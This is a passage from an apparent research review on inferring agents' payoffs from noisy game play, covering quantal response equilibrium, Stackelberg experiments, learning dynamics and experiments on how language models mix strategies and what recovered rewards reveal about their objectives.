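New opponents add no information about such an agent's payoffs in a one-shot game, and they can mislead an observer who expects the agent to respond. The second equation becomes 0.8 D(H) + 0.2 D(T) = −0.045, and the solution is D(H) = D(T) = −0.045. The observer would conclude that the agent's payoffs don't depend on matching, when the agent simply hasn't adapted to its new opponent. To learn more, someone has to retrain the agent against the new opponent or let it keep learning as it plays.

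Slow learning causes a milder version of the same error. If player 1's estimate of the opponent has moved only halfway from 39% to 80%, an observer who assumes it has moved all the way will infer an interaction of 2.5 instead of 5.

### Leaders who choose the experiment

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy before the follower responds. This meets both conditions, since the follower knows the leader's strategy and has a reason to react to it. An observer who is also the leader can then choose which strategies the follower responds to. An online shop does something like this when it sets a price and watches who buys.

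In *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, Wu and colleagues study a leader with m actions and a logit follower with n, whose τ the leader knows. They prove that m linearly independent leader strategies are enough to recover all the follower's payoff differences, by the argument above with the roles reversed. That is for a leader who sees the follower's exact probabilities. One who sees a single action per round needs a number of rounds of order

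m log(mn/δ)/(ρε²)

to get the average error in the payoffs down to ετ with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ρ is the probability of the follower's rarest action.

Against a perfectly rational follower, the leader has to search for the strategies at which the follower switches actions. With earlier methods, the number of rounds this takes could grow exponentially with the size of the game. In the coin game, the search would reveal that player 1 switches when the opponent shows heads 40% of the time. This implies that D(H) and D(T) are in the ratio 3 to −2, but doesn't determine how large they are.

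The advantage of noise shrinks as the follower becomes more careful, because ρ falls. The bound can therefore grow exponentially in 1/τ.

Learning about actions that a rational follower would avoid can be useful, because a follower who isn't fully rational sometimes takes them. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the follower gets 0.9 from action X and 1 from action Y, whatever the leader does. If the follower chooses Y, the leader gets 0.9 from A and 1.1 from B, so B is best against a rational follower. If the follower chooses X, the leader gets 100 from A and −99 from B. At τ = 1/8 the follower chooses X 31% of the time, so the leader averages about −30 per round from B and about 32 from A. B is the better choice only if the follower chooses X less than about once in a thousand rounds.

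Their method, PURE, has the leader play each action on its own and count the followers' responses. In simulated games with ten actions per player, it recovered payoffs more accurately than methods that spread the same number of rounds over 100, 1,000 or 10,000 different leader strategies. One reason is that spreading the rounds leaves fewer for each strategy, so the estimated response frequencies are less accurate. Playing single actions is also more practical because followers don't have to work out the leader's probabilities.

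When a follower's responses to some action are nearly all the same, a variant called PURE-Exp replaces that action with an even blend of it and a random mix, then starts counting responses again. This improved the results for more rational followers, although the results still got worse as τ fell. All the games were synthetic and ran for up to ten million rounds each, which is more than all but a few real leaders could play.

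A leader can also use what it has learned so far to choose its next action. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025), the leader chooses the action with the most Fisher information, a measure of how much one response is expected to narrow down the unknowns. It then updates its estimate by maximum likelihood and repeats. In 50 simulated runs of 20 rounds, the estimates varied less than when the leader chose at random.

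This method wouldn't transfer directly to the coin game because it scores each action by itself, and play against a single opponent mix gives information about only one weighted average of D(H) and D(T). With one of Chen and colleagues' three scores, the leader would keep choosing an opponent who shows heads about 28% of the time. The other two scores would be zero for every opponent. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that any single leader action is enough to identify the unknowns. This is true in their simulations, where the follower chooses from a continuous range and the spread of its choices is informative as well as the average. In the coin game, the leader would have to score each new opponent together with the ones already tried.

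Experiments can also raise the leader's own costs, since it is playing for real stakes. In a second method, the leader minimises its expected cost minus a bonus for information, and the bonus shrinks to zero over time. In 300 simulated runs, leaders who used this method got close to their best strategy sooner than leaders who never experimented, but by the end of the 100 rounds the two groups did about equally well.

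### Learning as a source of variation

An observer who can't choose the opponents may still see a player respond to different ones, because players who are learning keep changing what they expect of each other. In the simplest case, a player responds only to the opponent's last action. At τ = 1 in the coin game, player 1 would then show heads 95% of the time after player 2 showed heads and 12% of the time after tails. The log-ratios are 3 and −2, the same as against an opponent who always plays heads and one who always plays tails.

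Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, assume that both players behave like this, but their estimator ignores the order of the moves and fits only how often each pair of actions occurs in the long run. Since both players respond to the previous round, their actions within a round are independent, and the long-run frequencies are determined by two numbers, one for each player. In the coin game, player 1 would show heads 50.4% of the time and player 2 46.1%. These two numbers can't determine four payoff differences, but the frequencies after each possible last action would determine all four.

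Their tests don't show how well the estimator works when its assumption is true. In one, two players choose whether to go or wait, the data come from a correlated equilibrium, and the weights to be recovered lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The average error was 0.155 after 500 rounds, 0.433 after 1,000 and 0.131 after 2,000. An estimator designed for correlated equilibria did better, with an error of 0.084 after 2,000 rounds. In simulated traffic without any coordination, the estimator based on last actions predicted 72.6% of drivers' choices, but each encounter ended once both drivers had chosen, so there was no earlier move to respond to.

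Most learners remember more than one round. An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, assume that each player keeps a score for every action and updates all the scores after each round:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × payoff against what the others just did.

The player then applies the logit formula to the scores, apart from an occasional random choice. In effect, the player responds to a running estimate of how the others play. Suppose α = 0.1 and player 1's estimate of player 2 starts at the equilibrium value of 39% heads. If player 2 shows heads three times in a row, the estimate rises to 56% and player 1's probability of heads rises from 49% to 69%. That probability wouldn't change if player 1 didn't care about matching. So even chance runs in equilibrium play are informative about the interaction if the players are still learning.

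An and Du want to recover the rule that turns everyone's actions into payoffs, such as a platform's secret bonus scheme. They represent a candidate rule as a neural network and use it to compute what each player would have earned from every action in every round. From these payoffs they compute the scores and then the probability of the recorded choices, and they adjust the network to raise that probability. If τ is unknown, they can recover the payoff differences only up to scale, as before.

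They tested the method on simulated learners. With four players, five actions each and a randomly generated payoff rule, it had smaller errors than a method that estimated a separate payoff for each of the 625 combinations of actions. For congestion charges and public goods, a model that already had the right form had even smaller errors. In games with 40 to 300 players, the errors in payoff differences remained small, but predictions of the players' behaviour under different learning settings got worse as the number of players grew. The errors are for situations that came up in play, so they are weak evidence of the method's accuracy for combinations of actions that the players rarely tried.

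The observer also has to know how the players learn. If the observer in the example above believed that α was 0.3, player 1's estimate would appear to have risen to 79%, and the same change in play would imply an interaction of about 2 instead of 5. In every test where An and Du gave their method the wrong learning settings, its predictions were poor.

### Players who misjudge each other

Suppose player 1 shows heads 88% of the time against an opponent who shows heads 39% of the time. Heads may be better by 2 on average against this opponent, or the payoffs may be those of the original coin game and player 1 wrongly expects the opponent to show heads 80% of the time. The equations can't distinguish these explanations because they contain only the mix that player 1 expects.

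Mistakes like this are likely when players don't know each other's aims. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) gives the example of two cars that block each other because each driver is wrong about which lane the other wants. An observer who assumes that the drivers know each other's aims may conclude that both want to stay where they are.

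In their model, each player has an objective and an estimate of everyone else's. Each player uses these to work out a Nash equilibrium of the game they think they are in, then plays their part of it. The observer looks for the objectives and estimates that best explain the recorded movements. With two players, the observer must infer two objectives and two estimates, instead of just the two objectives. Khan and colleagues prove that, even with perfect data, ignoring mistaken beliefs leaves an error that grows with the disagreement between the players' views of the game.

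The larger problem is harder to solve, because a search can settle on a wrong explanation that fits better than any similar one. In a simulated lane change, the method at first wrongly inferred that each driver believed the other was heading for the middle of the road, which would have explained why they were stuck. When the second car began to change lanes, the method correctly inferred what its driver had believed about the first driver. Its estimate of the first driver's belief never fully reached the true value, because once the cars had separated, that belief no longer affected how the first driver drove.

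In this respect, a leader's public commitment is more useful to an observer than a change of opponent alone, because everyone knows the leader's strategy and the follower does not have to guess it.

### Reconstructing a policy by experiment

Frozen agents are more informative in games with many steps, because a new opponent can lead them into states they would otherwise rarely reach. The opponent still can't change how an agent behaves in a given state.

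*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can exploit this. The targets are 75 hidden programs, written by language models, that play five games, including poker and a contest between robot tanks. Over five rounds, a model tries to write a program that makes the same moves as a target. It watches the target play against various opponents, and in each round it can write up to five opponents of its own as experiments. The score is based on the average difference between the two programs' moves, so betting 90 chips when the target bets 100 counts as a much smaller error than folding.

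The twelve models tested removed between 34% and 72% of this difference compared with a simple starting program. GPT-5.5 roughly halved its remaining error when it had better tools and more time to reason, so larger reductions are possible.

In most comparisons, a model did better when it could run experiments than when it could only watch, but the average gain was modest for the stronger models and about zero for the weaker ones. GPT-5 wrote a cautious opponent for a snake game so that games would last longer and reach more varied positions. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted opponents that did nothing. In three of the five games, results varied so much between runs that small differences mean little.

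The reconstructed programs were useful even when they were imperfect. When Rahmani and colleagues gave them to models trying to beat the same targets, the models won more often than without them, though less often than with the targets' actual code.

The models here recover a policy, a rule for what to do in each state, rather than a reward. A policy is enough to beat a frozen opponent, and an accurate copy also predicts the target's moves without anyone having to solve the game. But we can't predict from a policy alone how play would change if the payoffs did, just as we can't from a count of past heads in the coin game.

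Inferring a reward from these programs would also be difficult. They always make the same move in the same state, so there are no frequencies to turn into payoff differences. At best, we can infer that each move was at least as good as the alternatives, as with the hunters who always chose Stag. Even that assumes the program is maximising something, and many are collections of rules of thumb.

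## How well the noise model fits people and language models

Testing whether people or language models follow the noise model requires experiments in which they play games with known payoffs. Simulations can't test this, because simulated players follow the model by construction. Play in games with unknown payoffs can't test it either, because any play that uses every action is a logit equilibrium of some zero-sum game.

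### Errors that can explain anything

A QRE makes testable predictions only if we restrict the errors. Haile and colleagues prove that it isn't enough to require every action's error to have the same distribution and an average of zero.

A good fit in one game is uninformative by itself, however many rounds the players play, because in any game with finitely many actions we can choose errors that produce any frequency of play. Suppose a player chooses between A and B after adding a random error to the value of each, and B is worth 1 more. B's error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10. A's error is always 2 higher than B's, unless that would take it above 10, in which case it is 18 lower. A's error is therefore also spread evenly between −10 and 10. But A looks better whenever B's error is below 8, so the player chooses the worse action 90% of the time. Replacing 10 with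 another number gives any other frequency.

*Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) contains a similar result for a more general model. If players' beliefs are unrestricted, the model can fit any play that uses every action. A suitable restriction leaves only one possible outcome in a game where all payoffs are equal.

The logit formula is much stricter. In the coin game with known payoffs, it keeps player 1's probability of heads between 0.40 and about 0.52 at every τ, so a player 1 who showed heads 70% of the time would contradict the model. Haile and colleagues point out that the formula is stricter still when players have more than two actions, but can restrict play only weakly in symmetric games with two actions.

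Goeree, Holt and Palfrey replied in 2005 with a version called regular QRE, which restricts how players respond to payoffs instead of restricting the errors. According to *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Rationalizability* (2021), they showed that this version can be tested, and that errors added to payoffs can't reproduce all the behaviour it allows. According to *S Equilibrium* (2023), regular QRE requires players to use every action, respond continuously to expected payoffs, choose better actions more often than worse ones, and choose an action more often when its payoff rises. The player who chose A 90% of the time breaks the requirement to choose better actions more often.

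*Empirical Equilibrium* (2018) shows that any play that uses every action and chooses better-paying actions more often is a regular QRE under some rule for responding to payoffs. An observer who assumes only regular QRE can therefore learn which of two actions pays more on average. Learning how much more requires the logit formula or something equally specific.

Stricter assumptions also have a drawback. *The paradox of monotone structural QRE* (2019) describes the dispute as a conflict between making a theory falsifiable and specifying it correctly. When a player has three or more actions, restricting the errors to guarantee that the player chooses better actions more often may exclude some play that meets this condition.

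### Changing one player's prize

The standard test uses a matching-pennies game and changes one player's payoffs while leaving the other's alone. The coin game won't do, because a bigger prize for player 1 is also a bigger loss for player 2. In the usual version, Row wants to match and Column wants to mismatch:

| Row's payoff, Column's payoff | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
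| Row: Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The experimenter raises k, which affects only Row's payoff. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's mix depends on the other player's payoffs, so Column plays Left with probability 1/k, while Row plays Top half the time whatever k is. Most people find it odd that Row's predicted play doesn't depend on Row's own payoff.

A noisy Row does respond to k. In the logit equilibrium with τ = 1, Row chooses Top 50% of the time at k = 2, 66% at k = 4 and 84% at k = 8. Column chooses Left 50%, 42% and 33% of the time at the same values of k, a much smaller change than the Nash equilibrium predicts.

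People respond even more strongly. Foster reports in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) that 96% of subjects chose Top when Goeree and Holt ran a game with the payoff ratios of k = 8 in 2001. The direction of this effect supports QRE over Nash, but the effect is too large for a logit equilibrium in which both players have the same temperature τ, because no value of τ makes Row choose Top more than about 85% of the time at k = 8. If τ is high, Row's choices are too noisy, and if it is low, Column avoids Left so consistently that Top loses most of its advantage.

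Haile and colleagues mention two other experiments in which the simplest version failed. In one, McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber couldn't fit their data with a single noise level and proposed a separate one for each player. In the other, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected independent and identically distributed errors in an asymmetric matching-pennies game, but fit the data after adding a parameter for risk aversion.

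Each repair makes the test easier to pass. With two temperatures, a logit equilibrium can fit any result in which Row favours Top and Column chooses Left with a probability between 1/k and one half. When a test does fail, it may not be clear which assumption is wrong. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2016) compares play across games and notes that its test also tests whether the subjects are risk neutral, whether their errors have the same distribution in every game, and whether they all play the same equilibrium.

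Players may also have wrong beliefs about each other, which a QRE rules out. In an experiment by Friedman (2019), subjects in different roles had qualitatively different biases in their beliefs, even though they all saw and played the same games. Friedman argues that the player with the more lopsided payoffs thinks more strategically.

Even so, logit QRE often describes average human play well. In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) fitted it to twelve two-by-two games that Selten and Chmura had run with people. On average, the fitted equilibrium gave each outcome about 99% of the probability that a perfect forecast would have given it. But *S Equilibrium* presents one game in which logit QRE matches the average choices perfectly and another that no regular QRE can match.

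### Six language models in the same game

Foster ran the matching-pennies test on three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Each model played both roles at k = 2, 4 and 8, with base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000. The prompt described a single choice against "another participant" and listed every payoff, but nobody received any money. Foster varied the letters that stood for the actions and the order in which they appeared, and began a new conversation for each choice. Each open-weight model made 1,440 choices for every combination of role and k, and each commercial model made 360.

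When the models reasoned before answering, all six responded strongly to their own prize as Row. Foster measured this response as the slope of the share of Top against log k. The slope should be zero in a Nash equilibrium, but it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36. Since log k rises by 1.39 between k = 2 and k = 8, a slope of 0.35 means the share of Top rose by about 49 percentage points.

On Row's choices alone, the models look like people and seem to support QRE. Column's choices are needed to judge whether Top was in fact the better action:

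| | Top, k = 4 | Top, k = 8 | Left, k = 4 | Left, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6% | 95.0% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8% | 97.5% | 33.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9% | 98.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 97.2% | 96.9% | 47.4% | 46.9% |

Top pays Row more than Bottom only if Column chooses Left with a probability above 1/k. If we pair each model with itself, Column chooses Left too rarely for this in six of the twelve cases, which are Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen at k = 4, and Gemini and Qwen at k = 8. Row still favours Top in all six, which no regular QRE allows at any noise level. For example, Qwen at k = 4 would earn an average of 1.07 from Top and 1.98 from Bottom against its own play as Column, yet it chooses Top 99.4% of the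 time.

The other six cases break no rule of regular QRE, but they don't fit a logit equilibrium with one temperature. At k = 8, every model chooses Top more often than the 85% limit allows. Gemma's choices would need a temperature of about 0.03 as Row and about 0.57 as Column.

The models were not actually playing against themselves, and they may have expected their opponent to choose Left more often than they do themselves. In that case they could still be responding to payoffs, but the assumption that they know how the opponent plays would be wrong. Foster read 68 of the models' replies, and Gemini's suggest that its beliefs depend on its role. As Row, it usually judged that Column would choose Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would choose Top for the large prize, so it always chose Right. If Gemini as Row had expected this, it would have chosen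 Bottom. Row, the player with the lopsided payoffs, is therefore the less sophisticated one here, which is the reverse of what Friedman found in people.

In Foster's data, multiplying every prize by ten moved no model's average share of Top by more than 4.4 percentage points. With a fixed temperature equal to the smaller base prize, the same change at k = 8 should have reduced the share from 84% to about 60%. The temperature would therefore have to grow with the stakes, which fits the earlier evidence from people.

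### Choosing without mixing

The inversion relies on choices that change gradually with the payoffs, but the models' choices are closer to all or nothing. When k doubled from 4 to 8, five of the six models chose Top no more often, although their rates were already near the maximum.

Even a model that chooses an action about 50% of the time may not be mixing. At k = 2 the two actions are equivalent, and Gemma as Row chose whichever one came first on the list in all 1,440 replies. The pooled share of Top was exactly one half because Foster listed Top first in half of the prompts. As Column, Nemotron chose the first action on the list 95.5% of the time across all values of k, so its steady 47% for Left depended little on the game.

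In all the sampled replies that Foster read, Qwen and Gemma worked out the equilibrium mix correctly, then looked for a reason to choose one action. When playing as Column, they chose Right in some replies because it had the larger equilibrium probability. In others, they noted that both actions had the same expected payoff and chose Left because it gave the two players a higher total payoff. An observer could mistake this tie-breaking rule for concern for the other player's payoff.

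Foster also removed the strategic part of the task by telling the models which probabilities to use. When they were told to choose one letter with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4, for example, most of the models chose the more likely letter every time. Across all the unequal probabilities, Qwen and Gemma never chose the less likely letter in 3,840 replies each. Fitting the logit formula to such replies would imply an enormous difference in payoff.

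The models could follow the stated probabilities closely once they had a random-number tool. In the matching-pennies game, Haiku used the tool almost every time, and its slope fell from 0.33 to 0.02. Gemma rarely used it at k = 4 and k = 8, and its slope stayed at 0.35. The payoffs were the same with and without the tool, so an observer who compared Haiku's play in the two conditions would infer different rewards, although the difference is probably in how Haiku carries out its choices.

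Reasoning also changes the result. When the open-weight models had to answer immediately, the slope was 0.34 for Gemma, 0.12 for Qwen and 0.03 for Nemotron, and the last two were not distinguishable from zero.

### Bluffing, habit and wording

Pechon-Elkins and Chun audited 1,855 games played by seven older models. These included a bluffing game in which each player gets a secret value from 1 to 6, claims that value or a higher one, and sets a threshold above which to challenge the other player's claim. Higher claims win points, but a player caught bluffing loses 4. In the equilibrium they computed, players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff and everyone else is honest, so players with values up to 3 bluff two thirds of the time.

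They tested several predictions about whether players with values up to 3 would bluff. The simplest gave each language model a fixed bluffing rate, regardless of payoffs. They estimated this rate from 70% of the games and used it to predict the rest. For the five models with usable answers, it predicted as well as or better than every equilibrium and QRE candidate. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 11% of the time, and its fixed rate gave the actual choices a typical probability of 70%, while the fitted QRE gave them no more than 50%.

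QRE's poor fit is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the payoff formula that Pechon-Elkins and Chun describe for their QRE estimates comes from an earlier specification of the game. That formula awards players the value they claim and adds a bonus for a successful bluff, and the real game does neither. A noise model with the wrong payoffs should fit badly. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 also bluffed more often with a 3 (88%) than with a 1 (50%), which is the opposite of the equilibrium pattern. Correcting the formula may not explain that.

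The audit also found faults in how the software read the models' answers. Some models used up their 1,024-token limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the software filled in a move for them. In the bluffing game, Kimi K2 returned an empty answer in 1,274 of 1,280 cases, and the software recorded an honest claim of 1 each time. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it recorded 78% of Kimi K2's moves as defections for the same reason. The first release of the paper had reported a fitted temperature of about 0.9 for Kimi K2 in that game and described its defections as strategically timed. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew both claims.

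A separate experiment tested the effect of wording by having two models play the bluffing game against themselves under three descriptions of the same rules and incentives, with ten games for each. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59% of the time under all three. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original description, 67% under a formal one and 65% under a minimal one. The cause of this difference is unclear, because the original was the only description to use the word "bluff" and also displayed the range of permitted claims less prominently than the other two.

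A game's familiar name can affect a language model's play as much as its description. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave Qwen3.5-9B zero-sum games as unlabelled tables of random payoffs. The model did well on textbook games with familiar names. In the unlabelled games, counting the best of four attempts, it found a good approximation to the equilibrium only 34% of the time with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Showing it solved examples first lowered the two-action figure to 10%. A good fit in a famous game may therefore reflect what a model remembers about that game, and may be of little use for predicting how it will respond to payoffs in other games.

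### More flexible models of play

One response to these failures is to let players differ in how far ahead they think. *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does this with truncated QRE. A level-0 player chooses at random, and players at each higher level use the logit formula to respond to what they expect from the levels below. The temperature falls as the level rises, and a level-2 player is half as noisy as a level-1 player. The predicted play averages over the levels. Each game has two parameters to estimate, the average level and a factor for how strongly players respond to payoffs.

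This model drops the assumption that players have correct beliefs about each other, which Gemini's choices seemed to violate. Jia and colleagues fitted it to 22 language models in 13 games. GPT-o1, GPT-o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest estimated levels in most games, though smaller models sometimes matched or beat them. Asking models to think step by step raised the estimates for only some of them. GPT-4o's estimate was higher with a female persona than with a male one, again with the same payoffs.

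These levels are hard to interpret. In a symmetric game with two actions, such as the Stag Hunt, a model's play gives a single frequency, which can't determine both parameters. Pechon-Elkins and Chun add that Jia and colleagues didn't compare their fits with a baseline in which each model chooses an action at a fixed rate. Without that comparison, a difference in estimated reasoning may only be a difference in how often the models choose some action.

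Zhao and colleagues relax a different assumption, that the players choose independently. In their correlated QRE, each player may fall short of a best response by a limited amount, called the slack. Among all the joint distributions of actions that respect these limits, the model picks the one with the most entropy. They compared it with logit QRE on the twelve human games and on 201,600 choices by six of OpenAI's GPT-5-series models in the same games. The table gives the average misfit, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, where zero is a perfect fit:

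| Players | Logit QRE | Correlated QRE |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Two AI models | 0.243 | 0.235 |
| A person and an AI model | 0.089 | 0.100 |

The fit depends far more on who is playing than on which version of QRE is used. When two AI models play, logit QRE gives each outcome only about 78% of the probability that a perfect forecast would, compared with 99% when two people play. Correlated QRE raises the figure for AI models only to 79%.

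The comparison also favours correlated QRE because it has four adjustable slacks in a two-by-two game, more than the three free numbers in a joint distribution over the four outcomes, while logit QRE has a single temperature. Zhao and colleagues also judged both models on the data used to fit them. A version of correlated QRE with one slack scored 0.007 on the human games, which is a smaller improvement but a fairer comparison. For the last row, they combined separate records of people and AI models as if the two chose independently, so it is unsurprising that logit QRE did better there.

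Correlated QRE had a clearer advantage in larger games. It fitted better in 111 of 147 pairings of models in games with three to seven actions per player, and in all 56 combinations in a three-player game. But a more flexible model isn't necessarily better for an observer who doesn't know the payoffs, because the more behaviour the model can explain by adjusting slacks or levels, the less the observer can learn about the payoffs from that behaviour.

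### What the inversion returns when the model is wrong

Suppose an observer watches Qwen play both roles at k = 4, knows every payoff except k, and assumes a logit equilibrium with one temperature. Column's payoffs are all known, so Column's equation gives the temperature:

(1 − 2 × 0.994)/τ = log(0.023/0.977), so τ ≈ 0.26.

Row's equation then gives the prize:

0.023k − 1 = 0.26 × log(0.994/0.006), so k ≈ 100.

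The true value is 4. With a base prize of $10, the observer would conclude that Row was playing for about $1,000 instead of $40. Top was a poor choice against this Column, and a logit equilibrium can account for Row's choices only if the prize is very large. With two unknowns, no equation is left over to reveal the error.

Habits and wording lead to similar errors. At k = 2, when playing as Row, the three commercial models each chose the first-listed action in at least 348 of 360 replies. An observer who saw only one listing order would infer that this action was worth at least 3.4τ more than the other, although the two were equivalent. In the bluffing game, GPT-4o-mini's choices imply that bluffing with a low value is worth on average 2.5τ less than honesty under the original description and 0.7τ more under the formal one.

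Changing the order or the wording would expose these two errors. Changing the payoffs is a more general test, but one accurate prediction can mislead. If the prize in Qwen's game doubled, an observer who had settled on k = 100 would predict that Row almost always chooses Top and that Column chooses Left about 2% of the time. Qwen's actual figures at k = 8 are very close, at 99.4% and 1.6%. If the prize halved, the observer would predict 94% and 3%, but at k = 2 Qwen chose Top 50% of the time and Left 49%.

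## What a recovered reward says about an AI agent's objectives

The prize of 100 that an observer would infer from Qwen's play is just the number that makes the logit formula fit. It is not the prize Qwen was offered, and there is no reason to think anyone trained Qwen to pursue it. People who talk about an AI agent's reward may mean a number like this or one of three other things.

### Four meanings of an agent's reward

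The training reward is the number that the agent's training process was designed to increase. The explanatory reward is the reward function that best accounts for the observed play, given a model of the noise. A predictive reward also correctly predicts play in new situations, such as those with a different prize or opponent. A represented goal is something inside the agent that stands for an outcome and steers the agent's actions towards it.

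A reward recovered from an agent's play can easily fail to describe the agent's objectives. Suppose two agents learned the coin game by playing against each other at τ = 1, and their developers then froze them. In the version where a mismatch pays 0, the observer recovers payoffs of 3 for two heads and 2 for two tails, which are exactly the training rewards. If the prize for two heads then rises by 3, an observer using these payoffs would predict that player 1 will show heads less often, but a frozen agent will play as before. The prediction will hold only after someone retrains both agents. The agent may also not represent a goal at all, since it needs only a stored probability of heads to play this game.

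The method directly gives the set of explanatory rewards, those that fit the observed play. To treat one of these as the training reward, the observer has to assume that the agents finished training and that the observed game is the one they trained on. The observer also has to know the form of the training objective, including τ, and enough about the features to rule out other payoffs. Even then, the developers may have added a shaping term to the rewards, which the observer couldn't detect because it leaves play unchanged.

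Developers rarely train a language model on the game that an observer later uses to study it. They may have trained it to write responses that people prefer, or to pass coding tests, with no payoffs for showing heads or tails. A reward recovered from such a game explains the model's play and may also predict it.

An inferred reward can predict an agent's behaviour without being fully identified. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 proof that inferred rewards transfer to new environments if the effects of actions differ enough across the observed environments. In a game, varied opponents can provide similar differences. These predictions also require that the agent respond to the new situation and that the noise in its choices follow the same formula there.

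An agent's play alone can never show that it represents a goal, because two agents that work quite differently inside can choose each action with the same probability in every situation.

### Agents that suit the method

The method works best on agents whose training included an entropy bonus. Magnetic mirror descent, a damped update rule from Sokota and colleagues, leads players in a zero-sum game to a quantal response equilibrium, so the logit formula describes the trained agents by design. The rule is also practical, since in games small enough to store in a table it was the first standard reinforcement learning method to perform competitively with counterfactual regret minimisation, an established way to solve games like poker.

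An observer can often read an AI agent's action probabilities from the network's output instead of estimating them by counting actions. This removes the sampling error, which was the main obstacle when players were very precise. An observer with a copy of the agents can also start the game from any position, so rare states are no harder to study than common ones.

The remaining error comes from training. Suppose both players start from an even mix of heads and tails and use Sokota and colleagues' rule at τ = 1, with a step size of 1/4. The true payoffs are 3 for two heads and 2 for two tails. The players' exact probabilities imply payoffs of 1.46 and 0.71 after five updates, and 2.96 and 1.83 after ten. Measuring the probabilities more precisely wouldn't help, because the agents haven't reached the equilibrium.

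### Training from a reference policy

Developers of language models commonly use a different penalty. They start from an existing model, called the reference policy μ₀, and penalise the new model for moving away from it. The model then maximises

Σ μ(a)r(a) − τ Σ μ(a) log(μ(a)/μ₀(a)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from μ₀. Splitting its logarithm into two parts gives the usual entropy bonus plus τ Σ μ(a) log μ₀(a), which has the same effect as adding τ log μ₀(a) to the payoff of each action. The solution is therefore the logit formula with this addition:

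μ(a) ∝ μ₀(a) exp(r(a)/τ).

The plain method attributes the reference policy's bias toward certain actions to their payoffs. Suppose the reference policy picks one of two actions 90% of the time, and both actions have the same payoff. The trained model also picks that action 90% of the time, and the plain method at τ = 1 gives a payoff gap of log 9, or about 2.2. The method can also miss a real gap. If training has reduced the action's probability from 90% to 50%, the method gives equal payoffs, although this action's payoff must be about 2.2 lower than the other's.

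The remedy is to subtract the reference policy's log-ratio:

log(μ(a)/μ(a′)) − log(μ₀(a)/μ₀(a′)) = (r(a) − r(a′))/τ.

In a game, ignoring the reference policy can reverse a player's apparent aim. Suppose both players of the coin game start from a reference policy that shows heads 90% of the time and train against each other at τ = 1 until equilibrium. Player 1 then shows heads 91% of the time and player 2 shows heads 42% of the time. From these frequencies, the plain method infers payoffs to player 1 of −0.03 for two heads and −3.92 for two tails, so player 1 seems to want a mismatch. Subtracting the reference log-ratios gives the correct payoffs of 3 for two heads and 2 for two tails.

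Recovering the payoffs requires access to the reference policy μ₀, which outsiders studying a commercial model usually don't have. If μ₀ could be anything, play in a single game gives no information about the payoffs, because for any payoffs, some reference policy would produce the same play.

Varied opponents help here too. If player 1 knows that the opponent shows heads with probability q, player 1's log-ratio in the coin game at τ = 1 is

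5q − 2 + log(μ₀(H)/μ₀(T)).

The last term is the same for every opponent, so two different opponents are enough to recover the 5, the interaction part. The observer still can't tell a habit of showing heads from a payoff for heads that doesn't depend on the opponent. With a language model, the observer also has to assume that describing a new opponent doesn't change μ₀. That is doubtful, given how much GPT-4o-mini's bluffing changed with the wording.

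### Sampling temperature and reasoning

A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score. The software divides these scores by the sampling temperature T and applies the logit formula. Halving T therefore doubles the log-ratio of any two tokens' probabilities. A model that gives one of two answers 90% of the time at T = 1 gives it 98.8% of the time at T = 0.5, although its objective has not changed.

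In a game, changing T can distort the relative payoffs as well as their scale. Suppose two agents learned the coin game at τ = 1 and T = 1, with no reference policy, and now play at T = 0.5. Player 1 shows heads 47.7% of the time and player 2 29.2%. The plain method gives inferred payoffs of 3.64 for a match on heads and 1.63 for a match on tails, a ratio of 2.2 instead of 1.5. This happens because each agent learned to play against the other's old mix, and the new mixes are not in equilibrium.

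An observer who knows T can correct this by multiplying every log-ratio by T, which recovers the frequencies from training, and applying the method to those. If there is also a reference policy, the observer should undo the sampling temperature before subtracting the reference log-ratios. In the example with two equal payoffs, skipping this step at T = 0.5 would leave a false gap of 2.2 even after the subtraction. Pechon-Elkins and Chun, who ran all their games at T = 1, say that an experiment on token scores would be needed to separate a model's own noise from the effect of the sampling temperature.

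Token scores are less useful when a model reasons before it answers, because most of the randomness in its choice is resolved during the reasoning. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, interrupted a model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose one of four moves. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

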